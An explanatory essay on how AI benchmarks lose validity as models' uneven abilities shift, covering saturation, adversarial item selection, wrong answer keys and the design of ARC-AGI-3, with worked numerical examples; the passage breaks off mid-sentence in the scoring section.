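# Designing AI evaluation suites that stay valid as uneven abilities shift

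## Uneven abilities and what makes a test valid

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, puzzles or other tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI systems, and several benchmarks that together describe what a system can do make up an evaluation suite. Exams for people rely on the fact that someone who can answer the hard questions can usually answer the easy ones too. AI models fail some easy items while passing harder ones, and where this happens changes from one generation of models to the next. Their scores are therefore harder to interpret than exam marks, and harder to compare over time.

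Mathematics and clock reading show the problem. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school-age mathematicians, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of the 42 points, enough for a gold medal (Chen, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026). The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), announced full marks in July 2026, the first for any AI. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). General-purpose models reach the same level. In the test behind Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored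 42 out of 42, with other AI models as graders and only its best attempt at each problem counted. The cutoff for gold was 29, and the median contestant scored 16.

GPT-5.6 Sol also misreads one analog clock in three on ClockBench, which Alek Safar released in September 2025 with 180 custom clock faces and 720 questions. At launch, five people read the clocks with 89.1% accuracy, while the best of eleven models scored 13.3% (The Decoder, *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*). The median error was three minutes for people and an hour for the best model. By April 2026 the top model had reached 50.6% (Agarwal, 2026, *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*). As of September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.7%, compared with 90.7% for people (Illingworth, 2026, *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*).

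The gap is real but closing fast, and it may already have closed on ordinary dials. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) used two AI readers to tell the time on clocks in 1,799 AI-generated images, and they agreed on 96 to 97% of the dials. Agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy, since two readers can make the same mistake, and the dials weren't designed to be difficult. AI models still struggle with harder images. The best score on Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), which asks questions about scientific images, was 64% in early November, though many people could struggle with such images too.

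### The idea and its vocabulary

The observation is older than language models. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, trace it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation while low-level perception took a great deal. This became known as Moravec's paradox. The current name comes from a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who found that the line between tasks AI could and could not take over did not follow how difficult people found them. They called the uneven boundary a jagged frontier. (Press accounts, VentureBeat among them, credit the phrase to Ethan Mollick, one of the study's co-authors.)

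Winning Olympiad gold while misreading clocks fits Moravec's paradox, but other cases fit it badly. Morris and colleagues also recall GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which handled complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. The paradox predicts weakness in perception, whereas arithmetic is what computers had always done best. Six years later, mathematics is among the strongest abilities of OpenAI's models. Moravec's paradox is therefore a poor guide to where the next weakness will appear, and a test designer who relied on it in 2020 would have looked for weaknesses in perception rather than arithmetic.

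A capability profile is a system's level on each of several abilities, without averaging them. Jaggedness is how far the system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses departs from the human pattern. Because people's abilities are also uneven, Morris and colleagues use the aggregate of a human population as their baseline, so a model that beats people by the same margin at everything counts as perfectly smooth on their proposed index. Jaggedness therefore depends on both the model and the group of people chosen for comparison. If the group changes from average adults to experts, the same model gets a different profile.

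In psychological testing, the construct is the ability that a test's makers want to measure but cannot observe directly. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation of a test score. The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) credits the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl with formalizing the idea, and criticizes makers of AI benchmarks for often leaving the construct implicit.

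In ClockBench, a model has to report the time on a dial or notice that the dial shows an impossible time. It also has to add and subtract time, rotate a hand through a given angle, and convert New York summer time to the time in other cities, which takes some knowledge of geography. The site presents these tasks under the heading *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*. A score of 66.7% almost directly supports the claim that the model misreads a third of these dials. The claim that it is weak at visual reasoning is much broader and would also need evidence from maps, diagrams and crowded photographs.

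### How a shifting profile damages a test

**Scores reach the ceiling.** A benchmark is saturated when top systems score so high that it no longer tells them apart. FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, became saturated during 2026. Early in the year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved under 10% of its hardest tier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later solved 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model had reached 98%. Fable 5 did no worse on the hardest tier than on the three easier ones, where it scored 87%, so the tiers had stopped reflecting increasing difficulty before the top scores neared 100%.

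An uneven profile makes the ceiling harder to notice because abilities reach it at different times. If a suite is half FrontierMath's hardest tier and half clock reading, and a model scores 98% on the math half, further improvement in mathematics can add at most one point to the average. Nearly all later changes in the score will come from clock reading, even though the suite's name stays the same.

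Meanwhile, the systems still differ in mathematics in ways the test does not detect. In October 2026 the benchmark project First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems and had thirty expert reviewers grade the answers. GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. ProofCouncil, a harness (software around a model that sets its tools, memory and instructions) built on Astra, solved nine. A system running on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none.

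A new model can score lower than its predecessor despite being better at every ability tested, if the mix of tasks changes between versions of the suite. The mix changes because makers tend to retire tasks that models have mastered and add ones that models still get wrong. Suppose a suite's score is the share of all items a model gets right, and 80% of the items test mathematics and 20% test image reading. A model that solves 60% of the mathematics items and 20% of the image items scores 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52%. Its successor solves 90% and 30%, but by then the suite is 20% mathematics and 80% image reading, so the new model scores 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 30 = 42%.

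The two scores that nobody published explain the drop:

| | Old mix (80/20) | New mix (20/80) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (60%, 20%) | 52% | 28% |
| New model (90%, 30%) | 78% | 42% |

The difference down each column is the effect of the better model, and the difference across each row is the effect of the new mix. The published scores lie on the diagonal, so the change between them combines a 26-point gain from the better model under the old mix with a 36-point loss from then changing the mix. A smaller change in the mix can also reverse the result. With a share *w* of mathematics items, the new model scores 90*w* + 30(1 − *w*), which equals the old 52% when *w* is about 0.37. Any new version with less mathematics than that will show a decline. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

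Holding the mix fixed gives the correct direction of change, but the size of the change depends on which mix is used. The new model is 26 points better on the old mix and 14 points better on the new mix, and both figures are correct. Choosing between them means deciding how much each ability matters, which is a judgment about what the suite is for.

Real series have milder versions of the same problem. Illingworth notes that ClockBench has been re-run and expanded since its launch. No model exceeded 13.3% at launch, yet a later ClockBench leaderboard lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model several months older than the benchmark, at 18.9%. Some of the climb to 66.7% may therefore come from changes to the test rather than better models, though surely only a small part.

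Rankings also depend on the mix of benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports index scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. An index that gave software engineering enough extra weight would rank Fable 5.1 first, even if neither model changed.

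**A model may come to solve the same items using a different ability.** This change is the hardest of the three to catch because the items and the scoring rule can stay the same. To read a clock, a person finds the hands, tells them apart, judges their angles and converts the angles into a time. The 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, drew on a clock-reading study by IPTC (2026), a research center at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid. According to VentureBeat, models trained on 5,000 synthetic clock images improved only on familiar formats and still failed on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. A trained model's right answer on a familiar dial is therefore partly evidence that it has seen that kind of dial before, and is weaker evidence that it can read the hands than the same answer from a model without this training.

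Models can learn some shortcuts without special training. Watches in advertisements almost always show 10:10, and image generators reproduce this pattern. When Cazzaniga asked for three clocks without naming a time, all three showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. A model that always answered "ten past ten" without looking at the image would get nearly full marks on a clock test built from advertising photographs. Safar drew his clocks from scratch, which rules out this shortcut.

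Tools give models more ways to reach an answer. Artificial Analysis let models run code and inspect images while answering, and found that a brief look and explicit measurement could both work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, but Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. Models with nearly equal scores can work quite differently, and there is little reason to expect their approaches to carry over equally well to new images.

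A rising total doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* makes this point about two widely used knowledge tests, MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. Newer models score markedly higher on MMLU-Pro than older models did on MMLU, but the totals don't show how much of that is real improvement and how much is contamination, meaning that the items or close copies of them were in the training data. The paper proposes publishing every model's answer to every item. For clock reading, those answers would show whether the gains are mostly on the familiar dials.

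### What a score is for

A test is valid only for particular uses of its scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* points out that, under the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main professional reference on testing, anyone who reads a single total as a summary of ability should have evidence about the test's internal structure. Someone who only wants to know which of two models answers more of the test's questions correctly needs much less evidence.

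Ranking models is the least demanding use of a test. It requires enough items on which current systems differ. All the systems take the same version, so changes to the mix of items since last year don't invalidate the comparison. In the Artificial Analysis test of scientific images, Gemini 4 Carbon answered 103 of 161 tasks correctly on all three tries, and GPT-6 Astra answered 101. That difference is weak evidence that one is better. The Olympiad is now nearly useless for ranking the top models.

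The changing mix of abilities is a problem for tracking progress over time, which also requires choosing which subjects to test. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers chip design, cybersecurity, finance and eight other domains, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that anyone tracking frontier models should look where those models will have the most impact, and that weighting domains by their share of GDP is a mistake. That is defensible for their purpose, and the best model scores only 12%, which leaves room to measure progress. But despite the benchmark's name, a higher GDPx score would not show that AI had improved by the same amount at the work of the whole economy.

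Measuring how far a model is from human performance requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group on the same items. ClockBench's baseline at launch came from five people. The Olympiad's median of 16 comes from contestants under twenty who are among the best young mathematicians in their countries, and most adults would presumably score close to zero. "Above the human level" at the Olympiad and "below the human level" at clocks therefore compare models with very different groups of people.

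Predicting performance at work is the most demanding use of a test score, because the evidence has to come from outside the test. Even a correct answer may fall short of usable work. First Proof had reviewers grade citation as well as correctness, and only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. Kimi K3 scored 35 of 42 on the 2026 Olympiad problems in the Cline run, well above the gold cutoff, and InternetUA reports that it got full marks in a run by the investor Deedy Das. In October, every solution that the Kimi K3 system submitted to First Proof contained major errors. Its Olympiad scores are good evidence that it can solve contest problems, but they were a poor predictor of its performance in research mathematics.

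## Choosing tasks because current models fail them

When a benchmark is saturated, the quickest way to get harder items is to run current models on candidate items and keep the ones they get wrong. This method, called adversarial selection, almost guarantees low scores at release. It also distorts later comparisons between models, and items with wrong answer keys pass the filter more easily than items with correct ones.

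### From candidates to a finished test

Writers first produce candidate items with answers. The test's makers then run one or more existing models on the items and discard those the models solve. People check that each remaining item has a clear, correct answer and, if the test is meant to be easy for humans, that humans can solve it.

The method took hold in language research around 2018. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives as early examples SWAG, a set of common-sense questions from 2018, and HellaSwag, its 2019 successor, which used better models for the filtering. Another filtering algorithm, AFLite, followed in 2020. It trains many weak classifiers on random parts of a dataset, drops the items that most of them predict correctly, and repeats until few such items remain.

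Other researchers used the model while the test items were being written. For a dataset called ANLI, annotators wrote test sentences, saw immediately whether a model had understood them, and had an incentive to fool it. Dynabench (2021) turned this approach into a permanent platform. The defense in its documentation was that "benchmarks saturate". In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) accept this as a fair description of the problem but not as an argument for this solution.

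Humanity's Last Exam applied the filter to expert knowledge. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote questions for it, on subjects such as Palmyrene script on a Roman tombstone and the tendons around a small bone in a hummingbird (University of Sydney, 2026). *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports about 70,000 attempts at writing questions, of which about 13,000 produced questions that the models failed. Every model on the panel had to fail a question with an exact answer, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since models sometimes guess correctly. Human review then reduced the 13,000 to 2,500, but reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

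*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied the filter to questions that ought to be easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. A question qualified if any of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The team then wrote close variants of each question by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the layout, and kept only variants that at least one of seven models got wrong. This produced 315 families of five prompts. Four people attempted the original question in each family using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and the team dropped the 64 families in which fewer than three succeeded. An audit for ambiguity, wrong answers and unfaithful variants removed another 115. The finished test has 136 families of four prompts, or 544 items.

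Eighteen models then took the test. The best five answered 96 to 98% of items correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get every item in a family right four times, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Much of the gap between 98% and 86% arises because small error rates compound over repeated tries. A model with a 97.8% chance of success on each independent try would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra has that single-try rate but gets 16 in a row right 92.4% of the time, so its errors must be concentrated on a few prompts. Giving it four attempts at each item instead of one raises the share it solves at least once only from 97.8% to 97.9%. Its remaining failures look more like fixed weaknesses than random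 errors. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from prompts that a model missed on all six recorded tries, and the rest comes from prompts that it sometimes got right.

### What the filter does to scores

Suppose a model solves half of the candidate items with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, so it scores 50% on the whole pool. The test makers run it once on 1,000 candidates and keep the items it fails. It fails about 50 of the 500 easy items and 450 of the 500 hard ones, so the resulting test has about 500 items, and the model's score on them is zero by construction.

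If the same model takes the test again, it solves 0.9 × 50 = 45 of the easy items and 0.1 × 450 = 45 of the hard ones, scoring 18% even though it has not changed. The 50 easy items got into the test because the model was unlucky on the first run, and most of that bad luck does not repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The same thing happened with Humanity's Last Exam, where the panel models scored above zero when Phan and colleagues reran them on questions the models had failed.

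A second model might be equally able but have unrelated strengths. It also solves half of the pool with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, but its easy items are spread evenly across the first model's easy and hard ones. The first model's failures therefore don't predict the second's, and the second model scores 50% on the test. That is 32 points above the first model, although the two are equally good on the pool.

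The general rule is short. Let *p* be the filter model's chance of solving an item, with an average of μ over the pool. After a filter of one try, its expected score on a rerun is

μ − Var(*p*) / (1 − μ),

where Var(*p*) measures how much *p* varies from item to item. In the example this is 0.5 − 0.16/0.5 = 0.18. A model that was equally reliable on every item would have no variance and lose nothing, so the penalty comes entirely from unevenness, and jagged models suffer most. For any other model, the covariance between its chances and the filter model's takes the place of the variance, and its own average takes the place of the first μ. If the two sets of chances correlate at 0.5, the other model scores 34%.

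Stricter filters increase the penalty. With the same pool of items:

| Rule for keeping an item | Share of pool kept | Filter model, rerun | Equally able model with unrelated strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Model fails at least one of four tries | 67% | 30% | 50% |
| Model fails its only try | 50% | 18% | 50% |
| Model fails all four tries | 33% | 10% | 50% |

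Requiring four failures removes nearly all the items that got in by bad luck and reduces the filter model's recovery on a rerun from 18% to 10%. But it makes the comparison with other models worse.

Progress looks faster than it is for the same reasons. Suppose a successor to the filter model improves from 0.1 to 0.2 on the hard items and stays at 0.9 on the easy ones. Its score on the whole pool rises from 50% to 55%. On the filtered test it scores 27%, which looks like a 27-point gain because the filter model scored zero, but two thirds of that gain is regression to the mean. A successor that is no better but makes different mistakes could score up to 50% on the filtered test.

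Humanity's First Exam used a much less strict filter than Humanity's Last Exam. With five models and four tries each, a question that every model answers correctly 99% of the time still has an 18% chance of being included. Kelly and colleagues finished collecting items before 16 of the 18 models they tested were released, so regression to the mean can't explain those 16 models' scores.

The team also filtered the questions by human performance, but in the opposite direction, keeping only those that at least three of four people solved. This filter and the audit raised the human baseline from 80.3% to 90.8%. Because the baseline uses the same answers as the filter, no remaining question can have a human score below 75%, and four new people would probably score somewhat below 90.8% overall. The best models still beat the baseline on single tries. Whether they also beat people on consistency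 is unknown, because nobody asked a person to answer a question all 16 times.

### Rankings after filtering

Phang and colleagues measured how much the choice of filter model matters by running AFLite on four language datasets, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter. They then ranked all the models on each filtered set. In one dataset, MNLI, the task is to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most models scored 80 to 90% on it before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, where guessing would score about a third.

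The models' ranking changed with the filter. Nearly every model ranked several places lower on the set it had helped to filter, and none ranked higher. ANLI had the same problem. Its last two rounds used RoBERTa-Large as the opponent, and that model scored clearly below chance on them, while most other models scored near chance. A score below chance is odd for a capable model unless the test is a collection of that model's mistakes.

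Some of the reshuffling is noise, because when every model scores between 35 and 45%, a few items can change the order. On two multiple-choice datasets where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though not consistently. The experiments used small models from 2018 to 2021 that the researchers trained on each task, so the size of the effects may not carry over to current systems, though the mechanism should.

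Humanity's First Exam may show this effect. Of the seven models that screened the variants, three came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. OpenAI's models then took first, second and fourth place. If new models share some of their predecessors' weaknesses, a panel with few OpenAI models would select fewer variants that newer OpenAI models get wrong. But OpenAI's models may simply be better at these tasks, and a large panel effect is less likely because failures overlap a good deal between companies. In families where at least three models fail, an average of 61% of the failed tries fall on a single prompt, compared with 43% if each model's failures landed on prompts at random. A published record of which panel model failed which item would help show whether the panel's makeup affected the ranking.

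### Wrong answer keys

A model can fail an item because the item is hard or because the answer key is wrong, and the filter keeps both kinds. Suppose 3% of 1,000 candidate items have a wrong key, and models solve 90% of the sound items and never match a wrong key. They fail all 30 faulty items and 97 of the 970 sound ones, so about 24% of the finished test's 127 items are faulty. A perfect model would score only about 76%, and the test would appear to leave room for progress that no system could make.

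As models improve, the faulty share of the test grows, even if the writers are just as careful as before. If models solve 99% of the sound items, only about 10 of those remain alongside the 30 faulty ones, and 76% of the test is faulty.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, calculates θ, the share of wrong keys among the items that survive the filter, as θ = π*c*/*f*. Here π is the share of wrong keys in the pool, *c* is the share of wrongly keyed items that survive, and *f* is the share of all items that survive. Guo tested the formula on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, because people have since relabeled its 50,000 validation images by hand. Of the original validation labels, 11.1% are wrong. The share rises to 28% among images that one older classifier gets wrong, and to 61% among those that all 66 classifiers in the main group get wrong. Only 11% of this last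 group are the kind of item a benchmark maker wants, a correctly labeled picture of a single object in which no classifier identifies anything that is really there.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result from a smaller check on SST-2, a set of sentences labeled by sentiment. Of the 45 items to whose official labels a large language model assigned the lowest probability, 75% were mislabeled.

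Humanity's Last Exam filtered its questions strictly but checked its answer keys only lightly. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the literature. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*, reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers, supported about 50% and left about 20% open to interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the share of wrong or misleading answers at about 29%.

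That is close to the 24% in the worked example, but that example used assumed inputs, and the exam's own numbers allow a better comparison. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed the filter, so *f* is 0.19. If every wrong key passed, an error rate of a little over 5% among the submitted answers would be enough to produce 29%. It seems quite plausible that people who write very specialized questions are wrong one time in twenty. The audit can't prove that the filter caused the high error rate. Chemistry and biology questions may have had more errors from the start, and human review should have caught some errors as the set was cut from 13,000 to 2,500.

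In response, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagree with the official answers 15.4% of the time overall and about 18% of the time in biology, chemistry and health. With a single reviewer, the figure is 25%. That higher figure suggests that some of the disagreement comes from reviewers' mistakes rather than errors in the official answers. Still, 15% is a lot for a test on which developers advertise gains of a few points.

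A later audit of the whole exam, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), passed 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions affected only the worked solution, which doesn't count toward the score. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% on the text questions whose wording or answer changed, and from 33% to 43% on the whole text-only exam.

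GPT-5.2 and the other six models in the comparison therefore all did better on the repaired questions than on the repaired exam as a whole. We would expect this if the repaired questions were never especially hard and had passed the filter because of their errors. Another possible explanation is that the new keys are biased toward the answers that models give. Zhai and colleagues ran models on the questions to find suspicious keys and also used models to suggest repairs, though experts made the final decisions.

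A filtered test doesn't have to end up like this. Guo also examined ImageNet-A, for which people picked out clear images of single objects after the filter had run, and found that about 10% of the labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. That estimate rests on one annotator, who could not decide on 60 of the 200 images. AdVQA, a set of picture questions that fooled models, has fewer disputed answers than the ordinary dataset it resembles, possibly because it excludes questions that annotators judged invalid. The audit behind Humanity's First Exam indicates how much work such checking takes. It removed 46% of the families that had already passed the human test, although not all of them had wrong answers.

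### Finding gaps or measuring a level

Bowman and Dahl argue that collecting items that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They worry mainly about incentives, because a developer can top such a leaderboard with a model that makes fewer errors than the model used to select the items, or just different ones, for instance by avoiding the selecting model's training data. They also point out that this selection removes whatever the model already does well, even if the task requires it. If a later model lost one of those skills, the benchmark would not detect it.

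The best defence of choosing tasks this way is that the tests are meant to find gaps, and one clear example is enough to show a gap. Kelly and colleagues state that their items expose blind spots and are not a uniform sample of everyday questions. Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same variant of one of their spatial puzzles, in 78 of 108 tries, while the other three prompts in the family produced 11 failures in total. That result is useful to anyone who wants to improve these models, regardless of how often such puzzles come up in ordinary use. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, has a similar appeal.

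Hard items also make it more practical to tell the top models apart. Bowman and Dahl point out that going from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes the same fraction of errors as going from 80% to 81%, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many items. A few hundred everyday questions would therefore barely separate the top models, whereas filtering concentrates the test on questions that do. Bowman and Dahl would rather use larger, better designed tests with carefully checked labels.

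The defence fails when someone quotes the score as a measure of models' general ability. Humanity's First Exam supports the conclusion that models still miscount partly hidden objects, but not that they get 3% of elementary questions wrong, since its questions were selected because models failed them. The discarded questions can be more informative about general ability than the ones that remain. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam were near zero at release, yet about four in five of contributors' attempts had failed to stump the panel.

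Bowman and Dahl do think adversarial competitions can be useful. In these, people try to fool each of several systems, and the organizers compare how hard each one is to fool. Every system faces questions aimed at its own weaknesses, so no single model is at a disadvantage because the questions were selected for its failures.

### Repairing a filtered test

Phang and colleagues suggest using several filter models because this spreads the penalty. If the test keeps only items that every model fails, it targets weaknesses the models share. It also keeps items with wrong answer keys, as the rise from 28% to 61% on ImageNet shows. If it keeps items that any one model fails, fewer wrong keys build up, but the choice of models determines whose weaknesses the test covers. Using the same number of models from each developer would be a sensible start. Phang and colleagues warn that no combination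 of models fixes the excess of items on which human annotators disagree.

Rerunning the filter models after choosing the items corrects for regression to the mean. The makers publish the new result as the baseline, so in the worked example later models are compared with 18% rather than zero. The rerun doesn't make it fair to compare the filter models with other models, so the leaderboard should mark the filter models or leave them out.

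Checking the answer keys matters more after filtering than before, because filtering for items that models fail concentrates the labeling errors. Guo took 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers get wrong. A separate group of models reached 22% accuracy on them, and about half of their errors were on mislabeled images. According to both relabelings, only 444 of the images showed only the labeled object. The same models' accuracy rose to 44% on those, so the images were still difficult.

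The most useful addition is a set of unfiltered control items, which the makers draw at random from the candidate pool before running any model. In the worked example, both models would score about 50% on the controls, which would show that the filter caused the difference between 18% and 50%. Controls also show whether a gain on the filtered items extends to the rest of the pool.

The makers can also estimate the score on the whole pool. Suppose they keep all 500 items that the filter model failed, plus a random 50 of the 500 that it solved, and count each of those 50 ten times. On a rerun, the filter model gets 18% of the failed items and 82% of the solved ones, so the weighted average is 50%, its true level. This estimate is noisier because 50 items stand in for 500. It also describes only the pool that the writers produced, which was already slanted before filtering if they wrote their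 questions to make a model fail.

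## How ARC-AGI tasks are built and scored

ARC-AGI is also designed to find gaps between people and AI, but it is based on a definition of intelligence rather than a list of one model's mistakes. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much practice it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. A test based on this idea has to use tasks that nobody has practiced and that require only knowledge everyone shares, and it has to measure how much experience each test taker needs.

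Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series. In its technical report on the latest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation describes the aim as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The gap by definition changes as AI improves, so when AI masters one kind of task, the foundation builds a new version around something that AI still learns poorly. A model can therefore do well on version 2 and score near zero on version 3 without having become worse at anything, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure progress or decline.

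### From puzzles to games

Versions 1 and 2 of ARC-AGI, from 2019 and 2025, consist of grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a handful of paired grids, up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colors. The test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, the first grid might show green outlines on a black background, some closed and some broken, and the second might show the same outlines with only the closed ones filled in yellow. Version 2 has the same format, but its rules take several steps. People need about 30 seconds for an average task in version 1 and about 300 seconds in version 2.

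Version 3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games called environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. The player gets no instructions, so they also have to discover what counts as winning.

In the environment LS20, the player walks around a map carrying a symbol that has to match the goal in shape and color. Touching certain markers changes the symbol, and by level 5 one of the markers moves, so the player has to meet it at the right moment. Energy runs down with play, and yellow stations refill it but disappear after one use. One wrong guess about these rules can ruin a plan. *Schema* (2026), which tests an agent that writes its own program to model each game, describes a run in which a simplified version of the agent assumed that the stations were reusable, committed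 to 43 moves on that basis, and ran out of energy.

Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, cataloged the rules of all 25 public environments. They found 320 that a player needs in order to finish, or about 13 per environment.

### Building and checking an environment

Developers may build tasks using only the shared knowledge that psychologists call core knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes have symmetries and insides, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They may not use letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". Task names are four-character codes so that they give no hints.

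The developers also try to avoid resemblance to existing games, but they have only partly succeeded. Liu and colleagues had people think aloud while playing, and players compared the game with something outside it in 26% of the 144 successful plays. One player thought an object was a teleport pipe from the Mario games, then dropped the idea when it didn't work. AI agents made outside comparisons in 22% of their successful runs. One linked the environment LF52 to peg solitaire, and another linked FT09 to the puzzle Lights Out. Someone who has played those games may start with an advantage, although a wrong analogy can waste actions.

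To check novelty within the set, the developers ask whether one program could solve two environments while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs combined. If so, the environments are probably too similar. This threshold is very lenient. Suppose the shortest programs that solve two environments have 400 and 600 lines. The pair would fail only if a joint program had 500 lines or fewer, but any program that solves the second environment needs at least 600, so the pair passes. Two 500-line programs with 400 lines in common would make a joint program of about 600 lines, so that pair would pass too. Real solution programs are longer than they need to be, which makes the test a little stricter, but it mostly detects near-copies.

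Each game is then tested against random play. A program pressing buttons at random must not beat any level within 50,000 steps, or any level after the first within a million. The developers also map the positions a player can reach and estimate how often random play would win, which must be no more than once in 10,000 tries. The first level of LS20 exceeds this limit, since random play wins there once in 355 tries. However, the design rules allow lucky wins on first levels, which serve as tutorials and count least toward the score.

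These checks respond to a preview the foundation ran in 2025. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the winning entry was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen and otherwise explored more or less at random. It completed 18 levels in about 256,000 actions. The limit on random wins rules out winning by blind luck, but not by a search that learns as it goes. The main protection against such a search is a score that penalizes wasted actions.

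Ten members of the public then tried each environment at a testing center in San Francisco. They had a soft limit of 20 minutes per environment and a hard limit of 30. An environment qualified only if at least two of them, working independently, completed every level the first time they saw it. Otherwise it went back to its developer for changes. In total, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate environments, and 135 of those environments made it into the benchmark.

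The two-of-ten rule is a good check that an environment works and that an untrained person can solve it, but a weak check that most people can. If each tester has a one in ten chance of finishing an environment, the environment still passes 26% of the time. At one in five, it passes 62% of the time. An environment that fails can also be revised and retested.

This screening doesn't use language models, so it shouldn't cause the regression to the mean that affects filtered tests such as Humanity's Last Exam. The selection happens at a higher level, when the foundation decides which kind of task the next version should use.

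### Public and private environments

The foundation divided the 135 environments into three sets:

| Set | Environments | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Demonstration; anyone can play them |
| Semi-private | 55 | Official tests of commercial models |
| Fully private | 55 | The ARC Prize competition |

The semi-private set could leak, because testing a company's model means sending the environments to that company's servers. Only a few partners get the fully private set.

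Version 2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. Version 3 has more than four private environments for every public one, and the private ones are harder and use mostly different rules. *ARC-AGI-3* explains the change with evidence that the old format had leaked into training. While solving a version 2 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta. ARC files use that code, but the prompt contained neither the code nor the name ARC. A developer could also generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them, so keeping the test items secret offers little protection if they closely resemble the public ones.

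Making the private set different solves that problem but creates a smaller one, because a gap between public and private scores becomes harder to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set. The drop could mean that the model had seen the public games or ones like them, or only that the private games are harder. A few private environments built the same way as the public ones would help distinguish these explanations, since a model that had memorized the public games would do worse on these as well.

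### From actions to a score

Version 3's score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. It compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline, one level at a time. Let *h* be the baseline for a level and *a* the agent's count. For a level that the agent completes, the score is

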